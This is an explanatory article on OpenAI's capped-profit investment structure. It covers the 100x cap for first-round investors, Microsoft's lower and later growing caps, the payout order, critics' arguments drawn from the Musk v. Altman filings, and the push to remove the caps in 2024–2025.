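# OpenAI's 100x cap on first-round investors' returns: terms, critics, changes and removal

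## Why OpenAI created a company with capped returns

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 its leaders set up OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money from investors, and capped what those investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Once all investors and employees had received their agreed maximum, any remaining profit would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company. Later investors accepted lower caps, the 2023 terms let the caps grow each year, and OpenAI removed all of them in October 2025.

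Much of the detail in this section comes from documents in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, filed in August 2024 against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk alleged that they had turned a charity he funded into a business. Each side chose documents to help it win the case, so they give a partial picture of people's motives.

### A charity that needed billions

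Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands…*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers noted in a January 2026 ruling that OpenAI also committed at its founding not to be "organized for the private gain of any person" (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw).

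The founders announced that donors had committed $1 billion, but most of the money never came. OpenAI (2025) said in a court motion that it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. Musk gave about $38 million by the judge's count. Fortune (2024), citing an OpenAI blog post, reported that he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

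Meanwhile, the researchers came to believe they needed far more computing power. In 2017 they were training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and Sutskever explained why in emails that OpenAI (2024) later published. Extra computers had once let a laboratory run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a small group could keep up with Google. Now a single experiment could use hundreds of chips, and a cluster had to be at least 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. In July he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors (the chips that train AI models) to 5,000, for at most $12 million in capital costs. A charity of OpenAI's size could just about afford that, but he expected hardware spending to rise exponentially every year. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in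 hardware", a limit about 75 times what donors gave in five years.

OpenAI also needed money to hire and keep staff. Sutskever planned to expand from 55 employees to 200 by January 2020, and Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay.

The same email from Brockman has the most direct evidence on why donations would not be enough. He wrote that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite for investments". Fortune (2025) similarly described Microsoft and other later backers as willing to invest billions but not to donate them. But according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman said in 2017 that Holden Karnofsky, a leader in the effective altruism movement, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. That report is secondhand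 and includes no sum, and it is hard to believe the sum was in the billions.

An American charity can't sell shares to investors, but it can control a separate company that sells stakes in its own profits. A share is a claim on an organization's profits, and on its assets if it closes. A charity has no owners to hold such claims, and it keeps its tax exemption only if it doesn't distribute its earnings to private parties.

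OpenAI's founders considered other options before creating a company with capped returns. They negotiated with Musk over an ordinary for-profit company, but the talks collapsed in September 2017 over how much of it he would control. They also considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would have sold a new cryptocurrency to the public, but Musk refused to support it and Brockman came to agree with him. Musk wanted OpenAI to attach itself to his car company, Tesla, and left the board in February 2018 when the others would not agree. OpenAI could still have sold a product, but in a July 2019 statement that Willison (2026) quotes, it objected that this "would mean changing our focus".

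Personal gain was also a factor. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman wrote in his private notes in September 2017, and in November he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The notes don't disprove Sutskever's hardware estimate, and they concern a "b-corp", a kind of company with no limit on returns. But they suggest that OpenAI's public explanation in 2019, which focused on computing, recruitment and the mission, left out personal gain.

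### The 2018 term sheet

On August 31, 2018, Altman emailed Musk a term sheet summarizing the OpenAI LP deal for prospective investors. OpenAI warned in a large purple box at the top that investors could lose everything and would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. The Verge reports that, further down, OpenAI told investors it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. The nonprofit's directors would owe their duties only to the nonprofit.

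The term sheet probably contained no figure for the cap, though this is an inference from secondhand descriptions. The Verge's description of the exhibit mentions no cap. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, called the plan a "[p]retty plain vanilla for-profit structure", which would be an odd description of a company with a novel limit on profits. The judge also found no evidence that Altman had given Musk the specifics of the cap. Musk's testimony does little to settle the question. The sheet ran to about four pages, and *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* reports that he admitted in court that he had not read all of it. He also testified that he had no objection to a nonprofit with a capped for-profit arm.

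The cap existed by the end of 2018. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told him about it over dinner late that year. GeekWire reports that Scott found the structure "surprising and interesting" because he had never seen one like it.

### The terms announced in March 2019

On March 11, 2019, Brockman and Sutskever announced the company in a post titled *OpenAI LP*. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had created a hybrid because it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners share in the profits and mostly stay out of management. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

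Each limited partner negotiated a cap in advance. OpenAI set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment, which it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us", and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. An investor who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million. Employees also had caps, but OpenAI gave no figure. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

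A cap limits how much investors can take. It does nothing to stop them from pushing the company to chase profit until they have taken it, and OpenAI tried to deal with that problem through control:

- OpenAI LP's first legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake.
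- The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at any time.
- Where the interests of limited partners and the mission might conflict, only directors without a stake could vote. OpenAI applied this expressly to decisions about payouts.

Under its Charter, OpenAI was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, to avoid a race that would compromise safety, even if its investors then got nothing. In October 2022, Altman drafted a text message to Musk saying that the structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI has published the draft, but the message Musk received, as The Verge quotes it, does not include that clause.

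These protections had some weaknesses. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sat on the nonprofit's board while his charitable foundation was an investor, and OpenAI did not explain whether a foundation's holding counted as its founder's stake. Fortune notes that investors had no vote on management, but GeekWire found in court filings that "Major Decisions", such as distributions to partners or changes to the company's structure, needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. OpenAI also warned in the announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and although it promised to keep to the mission, it did not promise to keep the cap.

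### The first-round investors

In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI named only two of its investors, Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI before ChatGPT* reported more names and the amounts invested, based on an exhibit in the Musk trial. The last column below shows the maximum return on each investment under the 100x cap.

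| Investor | Invested | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Aphorism Foundation (Reid Hoffman) | $50 million | $5 billion |
| University of Michigan endowment | $20 million | $2 billion |
| A fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman then led | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Trust of Paul Buchheit, an early Google engineer | $3 million | $300 million |
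| Total | $133 million | $13.3 billion |

For Michigan, the exhibit lists a target redemption value (the total due to an investor under its cap) of $2 billion, exactly the announced multiple of its investment. The investors' claims were on OpenAI LP, and the nonprofit had no stakes to sell, so The Next Web is wrong to describe the university as having bought into a nonprofit.

The list may be incomplete. GeekWire reports that the $1 billion Microsoft agreed to invest in July 2019 made up 85 percent of all partners' contributions. If so, the other partners contributed about $176 million, which is about $43 million more than the total of the five listed sums. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even if Microsoft's share was 85.5 percent, the others contributed more than $169 million. Either the list omits some investors or the two figures count different things.

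The round was small by either figure. Scott testified that OpenAI was trying to raise $500 million, but it seems to have raised about a third of that before Microsoft invested, even though it offered a possible hundredfold return. That fits OpenAI's claim that the investment looked very risky, as does Vinod Khosla's account of his own decision. In *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026), Khosla says he invested at a valuation of $1 billion, wrote a check twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and sent his own investors a letter apologizing for how "foolhardy" the deal looked. He told this story after the bet had paid off, so he may have exaggerated the risk.

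### The argument for a high cap

OpenAI's reasoning has two halves, one about investors and one about the public.

Anyone who invested in OpenAI in 2019 was likely to lose money. OpenAI had no commercial product, and it hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Investors who want a profit accept a likely loss only when the possible return is very large. Suppose an investor gives OpenAI a 2 percent chance of success, where success pays the full cap and failure pays nothing. Each dollar invested returns $2 on average with a 100x cap, but only 20 cents with a 10x cap, which no such investor would accept. The break-even chance of success is one divided by the multiple, so 1 percent at 100x and 10 percent at 10x.

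OpenAI expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and employees. The nonprofit would receive any profit left after their capped claims were paid. If those claims totaled $17.6 billion, which is 100 times the $176 million above and leaves out employees and later investors, and AGI let OpenAI LP pay out $1.76 trillion in total profit, the nonprofit would get 99 percent of it to use for the public's benefit.

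The argument assumes that OpenAI LP's profits would exceed the capped claims many times over. That is a bigger assumption than it looks. AGI could be worth trillions to the world and still earn its maker far less, because competition pushes prices down and most of the benefit goes to users. The nonprofit's share also falls quickly in more ordinary outcomes. It would get half of $35.2 billion in profits but none of $10 billion, though a $10 billion profit would make OpenAI a great success by ordinary standards. These outcomes strengthen the charge that 100x was no real limit. Vice was already mocking the caps as "extremely modest" in March 2019.

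In the email that came with the 2018 term sheet, Altman told Musk that he planned to take no equity because he wanted to be free of conflicts. He added that he might want some if OpenAI was going to build something valuable that wasn't AGI.

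## Was 100 times the investment a real limit?

When OpenAI announced the cap, some people doubted that it would ever cost an investor anything. TechCrunch pointed out in March 2019 that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied, so it was reasonable to worry that the profits were "limited" in name only. It suggested that a cap of 10x or 20x might have achieved many of the same goals. It also compared OpenAI's pitch to offering great terms on Martian real estate, because nobody was close to building AGI.

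Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in an email to colleagues on July 14, 2019, which GeekWire found in the court filings, that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". It isn't clear which cap she meant, but she was presumably comparing a dollar amount with companies' market values. Microsoft's own cap was 20 times its $1 billion investment, or $20 billion, which would fit. If she meant that cap, she doubted that even a 20x limit was very constraining.

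Musk made a similar point at the trial in 2026. OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of his earlier testimony that OpenAI would not break its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," and added that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point". Musk was suing OpenAI and owned a competitor, so he had reasons to say this. The court never decided whether 100x was too high. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

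The critics' best argument is that the cap barely changes investors' incentives. Very few investments return 100 times the money, so in nearly every outcome, investors with a 100x cap keep everything they would have kept without one. That gives them nearly the same reason to push for profit as ordinary shareholders. Meanwhile, OpenAI can present itself as different from its competitors, and it can change the cap if it ever does well enough for the cap to matter.

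The AI researcher Alex Irpan raised that last worry the day after the announcement in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a post he shared widely only later. He asked how we know that 100x won't become 1000x. OpenAI did later agree to let caps grow, and then removed them.

Irpan, who was not really an opponent of the cap, thought 100x was about what people get from investing early in "a really good startup", but less than they get from "a stupidly amazing startup". On that view, the cap limited returns only in the very best outcomes. Whether that is good enough depends on what the cap was for, because it could achieve one of three aims and fail at the others: limiting what investors finally received, changing how investors and OpenAI behaved in the meantime, and leaving most of the value to the public.

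### How valuable OpenAI had to become

A cap "binds" when an investor would have received more without it. The simplest way to estimate when the 100x cap would bind is to treat the investor's claim as ordinary shares.

Suppose an investor buys in when the company is worth V0. Whenever the company issues new shares, the investor's percentage shrinks, which is called dilution. Let d be the fraction of its original percentage that the investor still has. If the company is now worth V, the investment has grown by a factor of d × V / V0. Setting this equal to 100 gives the company value at which the investor reaches the cap:

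V = 100 × V0 / d

Khosla Ventures is a useful example because its terms are public. According to Lazarus, it paid $50 million for 5 percent of OpenAI, at a valuation of $1 billion. The table shows how much OpenAI would have to be worth for Khosla to reach a 100x cap or a 20x cap like the one TechCrunch suggested.

| Fraction of its share Khosla keeps (d) | Khosla's remaining stake | Value needed for 100x | Value needed for 20x |
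|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| 50% | 2.5% | $200 billion | $40 billion |
| 25% | 1.25% | $400 billion | $80 billion |
| 12% | 0.6% | $833 billion | $167 billion |
| 8% | 0.4% | $1.25 trillion | $250 billion |

The cap could bind, although a 100x return would have looked absurd in 2019 for a laboratory without a product. Within seven years of the announcement, the only doubt was how much investors' shares had been diluted. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it removed the caps in October 2025, and at that value Khosla needed to have kept only 20 percent of its original share to reach 100x. The Next Web reports a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, which lowers the figure to about 12 percent. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI seeks $20 billion after cutting funding target, FT says*, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion by November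 2026, which would lower it to 8 percent.

The public estimates of Khosla's return are unreliable. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* put it at 86x on paper when OpenAI employees were preparing to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. The formula gives exactly that figure with no dilution, so Sacra seems to have ignored dilution. An anonymous web page, *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), lists Khosla at about 30x in April 2026, which would mean Khosla had kept only 3.5 percent of its original share. But the same page credits Reid Hoffman and the investor Peter Thiel with a 140x return as "angel investors" in 2015, when OpenAI was a charity with no shares to sell.

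Under this formula, a 100x cap is also much looser for later investors. Sacra estimates that investors who bought in 2021 had made 4.3 times their money at the $86 billion valuation, so they must have bought at a valuation of about $20 billion. For them to make 100x, OpenAI would have to be worth at least $2 trillion. OpenAI needed to lower the multiple for later investors just to keep the cap equally strict.

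### Paper gains and actual payments

All of this treats the claim as ordinary shares, but the cap applied to the money OpenAI paid to investors. A company can be worth $852 billion because people expect future profits, yet have nothing to distribute today. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was losing $14 billion a year on annualized revenue of $25 billion. Under the original terms, first-round investors could have had enormous gains on paper for years without receiving anything close to their maximum.

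Once OpenAI had paid the first-round investors their full capped return, their claims would have ended. The finance columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Willison (2023), imagined the nonprofit's board writing the investors a check for that amount, saying "bye", and going back to running OpenAI for humanity. Like a loan, a capped claim ends once it is paid in full, whereas a shareholder's claim on profits has no end date.

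The University of Michigan's $20 million stake had a target redemption amount of $2 billion, the most its cap allowed. That figure did not depend on OpenAI's value, but news reports treated it as the stake's current or future worth. The Next Web wrote that the stake "is now worth two billion dollars". The Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* repeated an estimate that it would be worth that much when OpenAI sold shares to the public.

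Michigan's claim was worth less than $2 billion while the cap existed, because the money might have come late or not at all. A buyer who was certain of receiving the full amount in ten years and wanted to earn 10 percent a year would have paid about $770 million. The claim has since become shares, so its value now depends on how many shares the university received and what they sell for.

So the evidence that the cap came within reach is OpenAI's valuation, not Michigan's $2 billion. The $2 billion does show how large a "capped" return could be. It equals a tenth of Michigan's entire endowment, which the Miami Herald puts at $20 billion.

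### Effects before the cap was reached

A cap can matter to investors even if returns will probably never reach it. For example, a start-up with a 1 percent chance of returning 1,000 times the investment and a 99 percent chance of returning nothing would return an average of $10 per dollar invested. A 100x cap would reduce that average by 90 percent, to $1.

The 100x cap was a real concession for anyone who took OpenAI's predictions about AGI seriously, but an investor who thought OpenAI could return at most 100x gave up nothing by accepting it.

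TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI could have raised the money with a lower cap. The best evidence for this is that Microsoft accepted 20x only four months later and invested far more than the whole first round. But Microsoft also got the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial license to its technology. Hood noted in her email that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure, its cloud business, than from any capped return. An investor such as a university endowment has no cloud business to profit from in this way. And even with a 100x cap, OpenAI seems to have fallen well short of its fundraising target before Microsoft arrived. My guess is that 20x was enough for Microsoft and too little for most of the others, but there is no way to test this.

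Hood's comment about Azure also points to a gap in the cap, which limited what Microsoft could receive as an investor but not what it could earn by selling to OpenAI. GeekWire reports that OpenAI eventually committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion for the return on its investments. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft has to pay for data centers out of the $250 billion.

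There is little sign that the cap made OpenAI less interested in revenue. This is unsurprising, because an investor far below the cap gains from an extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary shareholder does. In February 2021, while negotiating a new investment, Altman told Microsoft's team that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal in 2022 was to reach $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her this was important for keeping Microsoft's investments coming.

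GeekWire took these details from exhibits that Musk's side had selected, and Musk's side would probably have left out any examples of OpenAI turning down profitable work. It is also unclear how much a lower cap would have helped. Investors with a 10x cap would still push for profit until they got their 10x, and they would want it soon. A lower cap would only shorten the period of pressure.

Some later investors pressed OpenAI to remove the caps, which is good reason to think the caps could have reduced their returns. But later investors had lower caps and had bought in at higher prices, so this is only weak evidence about the 100x cap.

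### How much would have been left for the public

OpenAI told its critics that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe. Checking this requires adding up everyone's capped claims in dollars, because the multiples can be misleading. The five known first-round investors had a 100x cap and could receive $13.3 billion between them. Microsoft's first investment had a 20x cap but could return $20 billion, because Microsoft put in so much more money.

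Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous summary of the court filings, cites the judge's January 2026 order for a total profit cap "north of $250 billion". The summary dates this to March 2019, but the figure matches early 2023 much better. By then, according to the summary, Microsoft could receive $92 billion and the company that held employees' stakes could receive $150 billion. With $13.3 billion for the first round, the total is about $255 billion.

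If that is right, OpenAI would have had to distribute more than $250 billion in profit before the nonprofit received its first dollar, and more than $500 billion before the nonprofit's share reached half. For the nonprofit to end up with 99 percent, it would have had to distribute over $25 trillion, around a fifth of the world's annual economic output. The promise of "orders of magnitude more" was much easier to keep in early 2019, when OpenAI owed far less.

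The Verge described a 2018 Microsoft email about returns "capped at $500B" and applied that figure to Microsoft's $1 billion investment, which would make the cap 500x. Microsoft can't have agreed to that in 2019, since Ithildin's summary gives a target of $20 billion for that investment. The email also came before the deal. It may have referred to an early plan for a ceiling on the combined returns of all investors and employees, which would put it within a factor of two of the later total. But this is a guess, and the $500 billion shouldn't be treated as a term of any actual investment.

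Irpan thought the two sides were really disagreeing about AGI. In his view, the critics understood OpenAI's argument but didn't believe that OpenAI believed it. This explains much of the dispute over the cap, because someone who expects AGI to bring its maker tens of trillions of dollars in profit will see $250 billion as a small price for building it.

Irpan considered one future in which AGI came soon and OpenAI had needed the money, and another in which AGI didn't come soon and the investors lost what they had put in. He didn't consider a future in which OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world while still losing money, which is the case where the cap serves the public worst. If such a company later distributed $200 billion in profit, investors and employees would receive all of it without exceeding their caps.

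## How the caps changed for later investors, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI said in March 2019 that it expected to offer later investors a cap below 100x. Microsoft, by far the largest of them, committed $13 billion in three deals between 2019 and 2023, each with its own cap.

| Deal | Invested | Cap | Most Microsoft could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | 20x | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | 6x | $12 billion |
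| January 2023 | $10 billion | 6x at first | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | about 7x | $92 billion |

The multiples come from a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath (2026) quotes at length in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The lawyers wanted the deals to look bad, but their figures match Microsoft's own. The three caps total $92 billion, the same return on the $13 billion that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected in a January 2023 memo to the board, which GeekWire reported from the trial.

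Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, described the $92 billion as profit, based on documents from the time. Microsoft would then have received $105 billion in all, including the return of its $13 billion investment. But OpenAI's caps limited the total an investor could receive, including the original investment, so the $92 billion included Microsoft's $13 billion, and its profit would have been at most $79 billion.

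### Lower multiples, mostly in private

Microsoft's board approved $2 billion in 2019, but the company invested only $1 billion, with an option to add another billion. Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft hoped the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". They also wrote that OpenAI left the 20x cap out of its public announcement at Microsoft's request. The public therefore knew about the 100x cap but had no way to know that the multiple had fallen to 20x four months later.

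Neither company announced the 2021 deal, and GeekWire found that it stayed private until January 2023. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". He was apparently talking about new investors, and Microsoft's 6x cap is consistent with that. Microsoft invested twice as much in 2021 as in 2019, but the most it could receive was $8 billion lower.

On paper, OpenAI kept its 2019 promise to lower the cap for later investors. The multiple fell from 100x to 20x and then to 6x, and it started at 6x again in 2023. To break even on average, an investor needs a 1 percent chance of success at 100x, 5 percent at 20x and about 17 percent at 6x. It makes sense that OpenAI could offer less as success came to look more likely.

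Whether the caps became any stricter is another matter, because later investors also paid a higher price. Without dilution, the caps would start to matter at these company values:

- $100 billion for Khosla's 100x cap.
- $120 billion for a 6x cap at the roughly $20 billion valuation of 2021.
- $174 billion for a 6x cap at about $29 billion, the valuation that Fortune (2023) reported for a planned share sale.

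Dilution would raise the first figure most, and the calculations treat Microsoft's claim as ordinary shares, which it wasn't. Still, based on these calculations, the falling multiple seems to have done little more than offset the rising price.

Microsoft's later deals also gave it benefits beyond capped returns. According to Musk's lawyers, the 2021 deal let Microsoft commercialize any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI, and the two companies agreed to share the resulting revenue. In 2023 the companies set an 80/20 revenue split. It is unclear whether Microsoft's share counted toward its cap. If it didn't, the 6x cap understates what Microsoft could earn from the partnership.

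### Caps that grew by 20 percent a year

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that caps would rise by 20 percent a year, starting in 2025. GeekWire reported that a footnote in Smith's memo set out the same increase for Microsoft.

The increases compound, so after n of them a cap is 1.2^n times its original size. At that rate, it doubles in about 3.8 years.

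| Annual increases | A 6x cap | A 100x cap | Microsoft's $92 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6x | 100x | $92 billion |
| 1 | 7.2x | 120x | $110 billion |
| 4 | 12.4x | 207x | $191 billion |
| 5 | 14.9x | 249x | $229 billion |
| 10 | 37x | 619x | $570 billion |

The annual increases weaken the promise of lower multiples. After seven increases, the cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment would have passed 20x, the multiple Microsoft got in 2019 when OpenAI had no commercial product. But at most one annual increase could have taken effect before OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025.

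Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft's target redemption amount was also to rise with inflation, with the 20 percent annual increase added from 2025. She gives no formula. If inflation were 3 percent and the two increases compounded, the $92 billion would double in about 3.3 years and reach $265 billion after five.

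It is less clear which claims grew. Musk's lawyers mentioned the increase right after the $60 billion cap on the 2023 investment, which could mean that only this part grew. If so, Microsoft's total would have been $181 billion after five years. But Luciano-Adams applies the increase to the whole $92 billion. So did Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer at the trial, who told the court that the $92 billion would have more than doubled in less than four years. That is about right only if all of it grew.

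The evidence conflicts on whether the increases applied to first-round investors. The Economist described the 100x cap and then wrote that "this cap" would rise, which would take it to 249x after five increases. Musk's lawyers mentioned only Microsoft's cap, but this is weak evidence because Microsoft was a defendant and the University of Michigan was not. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, spoke of increases for "investors" in general, according to Luciano-Adams's paraphrase. Michigan's target of $2 billion is exactly 100 times its investment, but if the exhibit lists amounts before any increase, that figure would be the same whether or not the cap rose. The Economist's version is probably right, but the documents described in court don't settle the question.

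There is a reasonable case for letting a cap grow, because a fixed sum is worth less the later it arrives. A fixed cap therefore gives investors a strong reason to push for early payouts, while OpenAI may want to spend the money on research. If the cap grows by 20 percent a year, an investor who is confident of being paid loses little by waiting. But the nonprofit also has to wait, and it receives less in the end.

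Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the size of the return when Molo questioned him. He said Molo should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'", because Microsoft could have lost everything. That is a fair argument for a high cap but a weaker one for an annual increase with no end date. A fixed multiple could have compensated Microsoft for the same risk, and the nonprofit would have known how much had to be paid out before its turn came.

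### The order of payment

The nonprofit's prospects also depended on who got paid first. Kahn's documents and Fortune's summary of a report by the news site Semafor give most of the 2023 order:

1. The first investors got back the money they had put in.
2. Microsoft then received 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
3. After that, Microsoft received 49 percent, other investors and employees received another 49 percent, and the nonprofit received 2 percent.
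4. Once everyone had reached their caps, all remaining profit went to the nonprofit.

The first investors' place ahead of Microsoft was worth little because it covered only their original investment, at most about $176 million. They had to earn the rest of their 100x in step 3. Hays (2024) wrote in *OpenAI’s $100 billion mega deal doesn’t make a lot of sense* that Microsoft had "first dibs over other investors", which was true for nearly all of the money.

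If OpenAI had distributed $100 billion in profit under these terms, before any increase in the caps, the first investors would have taken back about $0.2 billion. Microsoft would have recovered its $13 billion from the next $17.3 billion. The reports don't identify who would have received the other 25 percent at that stage. Of the remaining $82.5 billion, Microsoft would have received about $40.4 billion, the other investors and employees together about $40.4 billion, and the nonprofit about $1.6 billion. Microsoft's total would have been more than $53 billion, still well below its cap.

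The accounts differ on how long the nonprofit's share stayed at 2 percent. Musk's lawyers wrote that it lasted until all outside investors had received their returns, which they valued at $261 billion in total. Kahn wrote that the shares of Microsoft and the other investors would "revert" to the nonprofit once the caps were hit, which could mean that each share reverted separately. Microsoft would have reached its $92 billion cap after OpenAI had distributed about $179 billion. If its 49 percent then went straight to the nonprofit, the nonprofit would have received about $45 billion by the time total payouts reached $261 billion, compared with about $5 billion on the lawyers' account.

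### The nonprofit's own claim

Schizer traced the 2 percent to a capped claim that the nonprofit held separately from the residual (the profit left after every capped claim was paid). The 2023 agreement treated the nonprofit's intellectual property as a $60.8 million investment with a target redemption amount of $6.08 billion. That was 100 times the investment, the same multiple the first-round investors had. Through this claim, the nonprofit would have received a little money long before it received any of the residual.

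Schizer put the total of all target redemption amounts at $275 billion, of which the nonprofit's claim was about 2.2 percent. Microsoft's claim was about 15 times as large, and he asked whether its contribution was really that much more important. His comparison leaves out the residual, which belonged only to the nonprofit and had no upper limit. Still, the agreement valued the nonprofit's investment strikingly low, at less than half of the $133.2 million that donors had given OpenAI by 2020.

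Schizer's $275 billion is $14 billion more than the lawyers' total of $261 billion. Kahn's figures, $92 billion for Microsoft and "some $150 billion" for other investors and employees, add up to about $242 billion. Adding the $13.3 billion due to the five known first-round investors and the nonprofit's $6.08 billion gives $261 billion, which may be how the lawyers got their total. But Kahn's $150 billion is rounded and seems to include the first round already, so the match could be a coincidence.

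### When a cap grows faster than the payments

Because the nonprofit was last in line to be paid, any delay in paying the others also delayed the residual. The annual increase made this worse by raising the amount owed to the others while the nonprofit waited.

After five increases, the $261 billion total would have grown to $398 billion if only Microsoft's cap rose, or to $649 billion if every claim rose. So it matters a great deal to the nonprofit whether The Economist or Musk's lawyers described the rule correctly.

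The increase worked like interest on a loan. If B is what OpenAI still owes Microsoft under the cap and P is what it pays Microsoft that year, then a year later it owes:

1.2 × B − P

The debt shrinks only if OpenAI pays more than 20 percent of it a year. If OpenAI always pays less than that, the debt keeps growing and there is never a residual, even if Microsoft receives billions of dollars a year. This assumes that the 20 percent applied only to the unpaid part of the cap. If it applied to the original cap regardless of what OpenAI had already paid, OpenAI would have had to pay even more to catch up.

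The first increase on Microsoft's $92 billion cap came to $18.4 billion. To pay Microsoft that much in the first year of payouts, OpenAI would have had to distribute about $28 billion in profit: $17.3 billion while Microsoft took 75 percent, and $11 billion more while it took 49 percent. If OpenAI had paid nothing until after the fifth increase, it would then have needed to distribute about $84 billion in a year to stop the debt from growing.

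OpenAI was far from this when it signed the deal. The documents Kahn saw forecast revenue of just over $1 billion for 2024, the year before the increases were due to start. By March 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $25 billion, but it was still losing money. The cap was therefore almost certain to grow faster than the payments in its early years.

But OpenAI's value was growing much faster than 20 percent a year. In January 2023 the capped claims totaled $261 billion, nine times the $29 billion valuation at which the company was about to sell shares, so the nonprofit seemed very unlikely to receive anything left over after those claims were paid. By October 2025 OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Even if every claim had grown by 20 percent, the total would have been $313 billion, so the nonprofit's right to the remainder could for the first time have been worth a great deal.

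## How the caps were removed and what the nonprofit received

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* reports that the money came as convertible notes, which are loans that can later turn into shares, and that the deal depended on OpenAI removing the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's board giving up control of the company. If OpenAI didn't make these changes within two years, investors could take their money back or renegotiate the valuation. Khosla Ventures and Microsoft, which already held capped claims, joined the round too, so existing investors as well as new ones stood to gain.

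SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, attached a similar condition to a much larger sum in 2025. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* describes a first payment of $10 billion and a second of up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", normally by the end of that year. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays those with claims on its profits, and OpenAI's included the caps.

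Estimates of the money at risk differ. PYMNTS reported that investors had made roughly $19 billion conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, counted $26.6 billion that investors might be able to reclaim. Keeping the caps would have cost OpenAI funding, but OpenAI had itself agreed to the investors' conditions.

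### The December 2024 plan

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. The PBC would run the business and issue ordinary shares. The nonprofit would own some of them and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" to invest at the scale it now needed.

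In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned the caps only when describing its history, though ordinary shares have no cap. It promised the nonprofit shares at a "fair valuation" but didn't say what the nonprofit would get for the residual, its right to all profit above the caps. The advocacy group Public Citizen had already argued that any valuation should include this right. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, objected that removing the caps retroactively would transfer billions of dollars from a nonprofit to investors.

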